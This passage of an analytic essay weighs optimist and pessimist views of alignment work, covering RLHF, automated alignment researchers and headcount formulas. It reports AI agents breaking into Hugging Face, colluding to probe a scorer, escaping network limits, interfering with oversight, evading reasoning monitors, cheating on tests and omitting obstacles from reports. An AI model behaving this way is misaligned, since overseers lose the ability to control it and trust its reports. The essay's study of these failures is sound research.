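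This reassurance is weaker if future systems learn less from human text. Dearnaley advises developers to use as little reinforcement learning as possible, but they are using more of it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that good tendencies from the first stage of training may not survive. With enough training on very hard objectives, a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model.

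### Correcting mistakes from one model to the next

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out an early case for learning by repetition in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who disagrees with them, quotes their main arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*:

- Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside.
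- They control everything the system sees.
- They can repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the system's memory each time.
- If a system secretly planned to kill its developers, training would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and use it for something that improved performance.

Byrnes objected that these arguments assume future AI will resemble language models. He expects a more brain-like design that keeps learning as it works, so every experiment would change the system being tested. He added that people can hide a desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose denied that the case depends on language models, and thought it held for almost any system that developers align by directly optimising its internals. In *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, Soares answered that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. He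 thought researchers probably could work out what happens inside AI systems, but saw a problem with timing because interpretability research is slow.

Developers do now run repeated experiments on a large scale. The claim that they control everything a system sees has proved less accurate, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, offered newer evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early in 2025 he had been nervous about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better aligned in September 2025 than Anthropic's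 May models had been, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike concluded that simple interventions are very effective.

His clearest example is less convincing than it looks. He reports that misbehaviour in agentic tests such as the blackmail scenario fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, but Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on situations like the test and did much worse in unfamiliar ones. Opus 4.5 provides better evidence. When Leike's colleagues removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to recognise tests, it became less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it recognised tests, its misbehaviour should have increased.

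Repeated correction also requires developers to survive their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at Redwood Research, thinks they will. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training is expensive, models improve fairly slowly while they train, and progress has been very smooth. This responds directly to Yudkowsky's argument that developers get only one attempt, but it depends on progress staying smooth.

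Leike is more cautious. He says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He is optimistic largely because he hopes AI systems can do alignment research before then.

#### Barak's graphs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, illustrated a similar position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), with curves he drew from intuition. They show capabilities growing exponentially and alignment improving with them, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. They also show scheming staying rare and society's readiness for AI hardly improving.

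Barak in effect claims that reliability work is the central work. He thinks the scheming graph shows perhaps the most important good news. People can arguably no longer supervise models reliably at scale, yet alignment keeps improving, because models that do not scheme or collude can monitor one another. He thinks developers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend, and that these will come from many rounds of experiments rather than from a single clever idea.

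One critic replied that nobody had expected RLHF to stop working on models less capable than humans. The worry had always been about what happens beyond that point. Another critic suggested treating the frequency of scheming as a product of four quantities:

scheming = resistance to correction × misaligned goals × evasion of safeguards × correct reasoning about its own position

If the first three factors are each 0.5 and the last is 0.01, scheming occurs about 0.1% of the time. If models got better at reasoning about their position and the last factor rose to 0.5, the rate would reach 6% with nothing else changed. A flat curve could therefore precede a steep rise. Barak did not fully accept this formula, because he reserves the word scheming for models that covertly pursue goals unrelated to their instructions, but he agreed that researchers should keep watching for a rise.

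### Layers and patches

Dearnaley expects nuclear safety, aviation and fault-tolerant computer networks, which rely on layered precautions, to be better models for AI safety than cryptography, where one hard discovery can matter far more. If he is right, someone who fixes one way of getting a model to misbehave has completed a small part of the real task.

Dearnaley also treats misalignment as a rate. The same language model can simulate many characters, so a superintelligence might behave well in 99% of its conversations and seek power in the rest. People already build reliable institutions out of unreliable members, and the well-behaved copies might restrain the others. He would feel safer with a superintelligence that misbehaved 0.1% of the time than with a 0.1% chance of extinction on the first attempt.

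The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose three safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a model has worked out how to evade all of them at once. Then about 2.1% get through, roughly 21 times as many. Unlike a failing aircraft part, a capable model might study the safeguards around it.

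Dearnaley accepts that people would lose to a hostile system far smarter than themselves, so he wants developers to make sure none ever exists. He doubts this requires a method too clever for the system to understand. Evolution motivates people with fairly simple chemistry, and he understands how it works on him but has never wanted to escape it. That example comes from one person, and Soares's example of contraception supports the opposite conclusion.

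### Whether RLHF was safety research

Optimists point to the history of RLHF, which turned language models into useful assistants and made their developers a great deal of money. Anthropic argues that developing RLHF was safety research. It says that work on Constitutional AI, AI-generated evaluations, automated red-teaming and debate would have been impossible without RLHF. It adds that methods of this kind make AI systems more honest and more willing to accept correction, and therefore better assistants for alignment research.

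Critics can accept all of this and still regard RLHF as mainly a commercial advance. Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and his two examples are RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which became possible only because companies had built models that reason in writing. If useful safety methods usually come from work that also makes AI more capable, excluding such work from the headcount would leave out much of what has helped. But including all of it would count people whose main effect may be to bring dangerous systems closer.

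Anthropic's argument also doesn't establish what would have happened without the people who first developed RLHF. Later methods may have needed RLHF, but a company could have developed it a little later for commercial reasons. In that case, its first developers would deserve credit for the time they saved and for how they used it, but not for everything built on it since.

Even if RLHF was safety research, we still have to decide how much to count someone who applies it to the next product today. Inventing a method that others build on is different from collecting another batch of ratings. Anthropic's category of alignment capabilities also includes algorithms that are too inefficient to sell or will only become useful once models are more capable. The objection that preference tuning is merely product development does not apply to people working on those algorithms.

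### Production alignment in late 2026

Leike and Barak wrote before the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

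An optimist can point out that the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, though by illegitimate means. Barak would call a model that exploits a loophole somewhat misaligned, and only one that covertly follows its own long-term goals completely misaligned. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into giving them access. He still considers the incident a failure of generalisation. The agents took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings, because this kind of training depends heavily on which situations it covers.

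For a pessimist, the coordination is more alarming than the break-in. Barak's hope that models can monitor one another depends on their not colluding, and Dearnaley's comparison with unreliable members of an institution works only if few of them misbehave at once. In this case more than half of the agents did. The evaluation had asked them to attack computer systems, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows that copies of a model can fail together.

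OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layered defences that start with isolated environments during research and continue through internal testing to public release. On 20 September, a model in training had used a configuration flaw to get past network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, says OpenAI concluded that developers cannot rely on isolation alone to contain a very capable model. OpenAI has since added a control system that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

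#### The withheld Astra model

Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it told users what kind of work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. This looks like the process optimists describe, in which a developer finds a fault before release, delays the product and tries again.

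The replacement also gives pessimists evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents released with new models, quotes OpenAI's document for this one. It reports that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as the previous release, GPT-6 Astra. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem to get harder.

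Pachocki had already warned that such monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Yet he also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Both could be true, in which case models are becoming better aligned while developers are losing one of their best ways to check that.

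#### Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the models Anthropic released in November. He notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the company's methods but reached the same conclusion.

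So even a persistent critic accepts roughly the same estimate of the present danger. An optimist can credit that low estimate to successful alignment work. However, Anthropic bases the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) only partly on its models' good values. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. A badly aligned model could receive a low risk rating if it were too weak to do much damage. Anthropic lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to what Soares fears.

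Anthropic has disclosed further problems since then. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its filing for a stock-market listing later that month was more worrying. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors that models, including its own, had been involved in attempts to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate and oversee them, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Companies have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong in such a filing, so its tone is a poor guide to the size of the risk, but the incidents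 it describes had already happened.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic itself cautioned in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". That same month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

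The evidence supports giving reliability work fairly high weight in reducing the risk from current models, but it is less informative about superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good to people who believe the problems are hard but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim to people who believe the problems are well beyond that approach. The events of 2026 gave neither group a decisive reason to change its mind.

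### What one more researcher adds

Even if the optimists are right and preference tuning and reliability work get a weight of 1, that doesn't necessarily mean another person should take up that work. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso's optimism led him to leave his job in AI safety, because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work when current strategies would be enough.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. On his current view, all future alignment research can reduce that risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, down from a limit five to ten times as high. A 5–8% risk is still large, but removing the same share of it now brings a much smaller benefit.

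The value of one more person can be written as

V = R × r × (1 − c)

where R is the risk of catastrophe that remains without them, r is the share of that risk their work would remove, and c is the share of the work that someone else would have done anyway. The numbers below are invented, except that the 1% matches Belrose and Pope's estimate.

| | Easy world | Harder world, same methods |
|---|---|---|
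| Weight in the headcount | 1 | 1 |
| Remaining risk (R) | 1% | 20% |
| Share removed by one more person (r) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share others would do anyway (c) | 90% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk (V) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

One more researcher is worth a hundred times as much in the harder world, even though both worlds have the same number of researchers. Most of the difference comes from the remaining risk, and the rest from the companies' willingness to pay. A researcher might remove a larger share of the risk in an easy world, because easy problems take less time to solve, but that share would have to be a hundred times as large to make up the difference.

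This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that alignment capabilities may be its most impactful research if safety proves tractable. That claim is about how kinds of research compare, not how much difference any of them could make.

Most people who argue for more work of this kind don't believe they live in the easy world. Barak opens *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) with the claim that AI safety will not be solved on its own, and the main aim of his technical research is to speed up progress on alignment. Leike writes that a solvable problem still has to be solved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. All three positions fit the harder column, where present methods make progress but companies may not pursue them far enough.

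Commercial incentives may produce far less safety than is needed. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to a level people accept from nuclear reactors. He does not expect them to do so without regulation.

The value of c therefore varies within production alignment. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra, at its release, as following users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI would have paid for that improvement whatever it believed about extinction. The same model had also become better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, a fault most customers would never see. A researcher who joined to work on that fault would probably add much more than one who joined to improve the spreadsheets, but a headcount would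 usually count both equally as reliability work.

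## Present-day work as preparation for AI systems that do alignment research

Someone who expects every current alignment method to fail on a superintelligence can still consider prosaic work on those methods essential and give it a high weight when counting alignment researchers. According to the groundwork argument, the methods only have to make an AI system trustworthy enough to do alignment research. That system would then work on aligning a superintelligence, much faster than people could.

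Several things have to go right in turn, so the weight is a product of probabilities:

w = h × k × t

- h is the chance that present methods make a capable system honest enough to do research without misleading the people who use it.
- k is the chance, given an honest system, that people can check its output well enough to rely on it.
- t is the chance, given both, that the research finishes before someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

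In an illustration with invented numbers, the earlier field has 550 people in prosaic work and 50 in foundational work. In the hard world, prosaic work had a weight of 0.05 and the adjusted headcount was 77.5. If an observer in that world sets h at 0.8, k at 0.7 and t at 0.75, the prosaic weight becomes 0.42 and the headcount rises to 281, although the observer still expects present methods to fail on a superintelligence. If the observer then decides that people could rarely check the research and lowers k to 0.2, the weight falls to 0.12 and the headcount to 116.

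The example discounts prosaic work for the risk of running out of time, so it should also discount foundational theory instead of giving it a weight of 1. An observer who gives human theorists a one in five chance of succeeding in time should give them a weight of 0.2 on this scale, less than half the prosaic weight.

Different kinds of work also affect different factors in the product. Training a model to report failed experiments accurately raises h, while scalable oversight and interpretability mostly raise k. An agreement to slow AI development raises t, so governance work also gets some credit. Improving a chatbot's spreadsheet formatting probably raises none of the three.

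### OpenAI's early plans

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out an early version of the argument. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working indefinitely as AI systems improved, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. It proposed instead to build and align a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can. People would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it.

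OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, but thought it was worth perfecting because more ambitious proposals would build on it. OpenAI's plan also relied on the claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. There was some evidence that such assistance works, since people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments on them, but a summary is much easier to judge than a theory of how minds generalise.

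A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

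The team planned to develop a way to train systems on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. It would then search the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes, and test the whole procedure on models it had deliberately misaligned. Most of this is prosaic work. Leike particularly wanted machine-learning researchers who had done little alignment work, because he thought they could have a large impact. Leopold Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement. A few months earlier, he had used his low count of alignment researchers to argue for recruiting such people.

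### Carlsmith's analysis

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike), meaning AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

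Carlsmith argues that building an automated alignment researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because the superintelligence could do the same research. He thinks building the researcher is much easier. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans working alone, but now considers that the wrong question. If he is right, a difficulty prior should include a separate estimate for the automated researcher. Someone could place aligning a superintelligence at the P versus NP mark on Olah's scale and building the automated researcher nearer the steam engine.

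The second route can still fail. The AI might scheme, or people might be unable to tell good research from bad. They might lack the time or computing power to do enough research, and even unlimited research at the level of top humans might not be enough. Carlsmith also worries about a shortage of training data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Researchers whose own results never transfer could still help by providing some of those examples and some of that feedback.

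#### Empirical and conceptual research

Research is easiest to evaluate when it aims to raise or lower a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. What Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research is the next easiest, and it resembles ordinary science. Researchers must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by making further predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a good record of judging this kind of work in physics and biology, so he is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research.

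Experiments and formal proofs cannot settle whether conceptual research is right, so people evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and often still disagree. Carlsmith's examples include theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall strategies. He compares the record of evaluating such work to that of philosophy and political debate, which he considers fairly weak. He would not count an abstract theory as conceptual if people could test its predictions, as they could with Einstein's relativity.

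He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take more conceptual research, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build the automated researcher without major conceptual advances. Once AI can do empirical research, it could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight and interpretability, and so improve the tools for judging conceptual work. Groundwork can therefore raise k over time.

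The distinction limits how far the argument can change a pessimist's mind. A pessimist who thinks the hard part is a long series of experiments can give k a high value, but one who thinks it is a missing idea about the nature of minds will give k a low value for the research that matters most, and may end up close to their original discount.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different figures. The commenter believed that one of the measurements relied on a false, unstated assumption, whereas a strict empiricist might conclude that the answer varies with the method of measurement. Noticing such an assumption takes thought as well as data, so an automated researcher might run every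 experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Carlsmith's categories partly allow for this, since he accepts that interpreting results takes judgement, but the example suggests that k for empirical research should be lower than a comparison with physics implies.

#### What scheming adds

Carlsmith first works through these problems for AI that is not scheming. A scheming system could sabotage its research or deliberately do worse than it can. Its errors would be harder to find, because it would have chosen them to escape notice. Evidence from its behavior elsewhere would also be much less useful.

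He considers three responses. Developers could use systems without long-term goals, since an AI can work on a narrow task without having a goal about whether the field succeeds. They could also detect or prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could take research from a system that may be scheming, provided they can check the work thoroughly and stop the system from doing harm in the meantime. He finds this option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

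The last response means that a dishonest system need not make the weight zero. If k′ is the chance of getting useful, reliably checked research from such a system, the weight becomes

w = t × (h × k + (1 − h) × k′)

With the earlier numbers and a k′ of 0.2, allowing for the last resort raises the weight only from 0.42 to 0.45. It matters more to someone who thinks honesty is unlikely. If h were 0.2, allowing for the last resort would raise the weight from about 0.11 to 0.23. Most of that increase would come from AI control and methods of detecting sabotage.

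In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. Anthropic later disclosed that models had been involved in attempts to interfere with their oversight. This is a reason to be somewhat less confident, though a model can interfere in that way without a long-term plan.

### Automated researchers in 2026

Two studies published in the summer of 2026 tested different parts of the chain. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results differed greatly because one gave the AI a score to improve and the other an open question.

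#### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied whether agents could repair ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. The work came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results, but not the test questions or an extra benchmark that Chen and colleagues withheld. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen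 and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger as well.

To compare these methods with human ideas, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of those faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

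Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky measurements. More surprisingly, in 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For faults that already have good benchmarks, guidance from experienced researchers seems to have added little.

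Another experiment came closer to the groundwork plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is some evidence that a model can help align its successor. However, Sonnet 5 had been improving the Opus model against the same type of audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains from their methods would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

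They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the monitor that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that tries harder.

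#### Two open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data have changed too much for a model that analyses tables. The answers were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up.

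Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web and send drafts to AI reviewers. One author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent.

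Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Developers have also released stronger models since. The result is therefore weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in a year.

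The study is more encouraging about h and k than the rejections suggest. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents gave up marketable claims when their tests failed. The human experts had no trouble recognising that the papers were bad. The agents lacked the ability to do good research, which the chain assumes by starting from a capable system.

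### Whether a safe system can do the hard part

An AI that can do alignment research may itself be dangerous. When OpenAI announced its 2023 plan, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level automated alignment researcher is already an AGI. If so, developers would have to align an AGI before they could get help with aligning one. OpenAI had listed a similar limitation of its plan, that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned.

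OpenAI answered that the system needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that such a system should be easier to align than one with general abilities or one much smarter than people. Carlsmith adds that it need not be a superintelligence, which would pose problems of its own. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support a weaker version of this reply. Agents did useful alignment research in 2026 without being able to take over the world, so AI can do at least some of the work before it becomes that dangerous. But pessimists discount this kind of work, and nobody has shown that an AI that is still safe to use could find the idea they think is missing.

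Honesty may also be hardest to secure for these questions. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical assistant called Helper that gives accurate answers whenever people can check them, because training has punished its false ones. When a user asks how a new economic policy will affect the deficit, which human experts cannot work out, Helper tells the user what they would like to hear, because nobody can immediately correct it. An automated researcher with the same habit would pass every test for measurable faults but become unreliable when it reached the hard part of the research. An observer should therefore estimate h for the research that people need from the system, because its honesty on easier tasks could give far too high a value.

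### Faster alignment and faster capabilities

An AI that can do alignment experiments can do many other machine-learning experiments too. Suppose alignment would take A years at the present pace and superintelligence is C years away. If AI makes alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, alignment finishes first only if

A / a < C / c

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research would take 20 years (A) and capabilities research would reach superintelligence in 5 (C). Both numbers are invented. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes two years and superintelligence arrives in six months. Alignment would still come too late, as it would with any equal speed-up. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than four times as much as capabilities research.

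In reply to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. The worst alignment failures might appear only when a model works for days, while feedback on capabilities usually comes sooner.

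The usual reply is that companies will automate capabilities research whatever alignment researchers do, so declining to automate alignment research only widens the gap between the two fields. Carlsmith also points out that bad evaluation holds back capabilities research, since a model that cheats on coding tests causes problems there too. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to fix some of the problems that would spoil automated alignment research, but only those that also affect capabilities research.

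Automation does make it easier to get enough time for alignment research. In the example, developers without AI help would have to delay superintelligence by 15 years. If both kinds of research were ten times faster, a delay of 18 months would be enough, as long as the agents kept working on alignment during it. Carlsmith also thinks that automated research reduces the need for restraint without removing it. A pessimist who gives groundwork a high weight therefore also has reason to value governance, because t may be close to zero without it.

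### Wrong research that passes review

The product also assumes that people will know when they have failed to check something. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that they may not. It sets scheming aside and considers how honest mistakes could add up to a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe.

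Alignment research contains many tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how far test results from a weak model apply to a strong one. Training an AI on human approval makes its work look right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes no human would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Most sciences eventually correct such errors, but in alignment the correction could come after developers have released the system.

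Even research without mistakes can mislead when people combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose someone starts at even odds and each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%, but if they all depend entirely on the same theory, they count as only one paper and the chance is still 33%.

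Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewer built into their set-up never accepted the agents' bad papers and raised many of the faults the human experts later named. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, developers could use the reviews to train AI to do better research. But the study contained no good papers, so the reviewer might reject every paper.

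This argument is also hard to use for setting weights because, as Carlsmith notes, human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. If they cannot agree on whether the work of several hundred colleagues helps with superintelligence, they will probably not agree about the work of several thousand agents either. A theorist who dismisses current experiments might not change k even if an automated researcher produced ten thousand more.

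### Counting agents as researchers

If agents do alignment research, it is not obvious how a headcount should include them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked on each fault. Each agent started a new session for every new method, with only a file of notes carried over from the previous session. An observer could count five researchers, about 150 if each session counts as a separate researcher, or just one because all the agents were copies of the same model.

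Counting hours gives a more consistent measure. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks for one person. Chen and colleagues estimated that running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors for its experiments, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 240 hours would cost $960 for agents and $36,000 for people. But an hour from an agent that tries variations on a known method can't replace an hour from someone who decides what is worth trying, so agent hours would need to be weighted separately.

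Copies of a model also bring less variety than the same number of people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights and training to make agents' errors more correlated than those of humans. If n researchers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard statistical formula counts their opinions as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. The correlations in this table are invented.

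| Group | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0.02 | 34 |
| 100 agents | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 agents | 0.2 | 5.0 |

The extra 9,900 agents add almost nothing as a check on whether a conclusion is right. They could still do a great deal of work, because ten thousand agents can run ten thousand different experiments. The same agents can therefore count for far more as labour than as independent judgement.

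The number of people able to review AI alignment research may matter more than the number of AI agents producing it. If 1,000 agents each write one paper a week, and 50 people can each check five a week, then 750 papers a week go unchecked. Doubling the number of agents would not increase the number of papers checked, but each additional reviewer would increase it by five. AI reviewers could help, as long as they don't miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the papers.

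When deciding where more people are needed, it makes sense to leave agents out of the headcount and adjust how much each person who works alongside them counts. A donor can buy more agent hours without anyone having to change careers. Someone whose main skill is running well-specified experiments adds less once agents can run them for a few dollars. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that a person who can tell when a research direction has failed adds more. Human ideas gave the agents no advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but people still had to choose the ten faults and decide how to measure them.

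## Counting difficulty more than once in importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors and career advisers usually combine a headcount with estimates of how much is at stake and what further work would achieve. A belief that alignment is hard affects all three. The result can be badly wrong if people apply that belief to the researchers already in the field but not to the next recruit.

### The three factors

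Holden Karnofsky first compared problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which looked for promising causes for donors and later became Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt (2014) defined tractability mathematically in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. His work led to the version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and expresses each of the three factors as a ratio.

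| Factor | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done / share of the problem solved | How much better the world would be without the problem |
| Tractability | Share solved / proportional increase in resources | How much of the problem a doubling of resources would solve |
| Neglectedness | Proportional increase in resources / extra person | How much one person adds to the existing effort |

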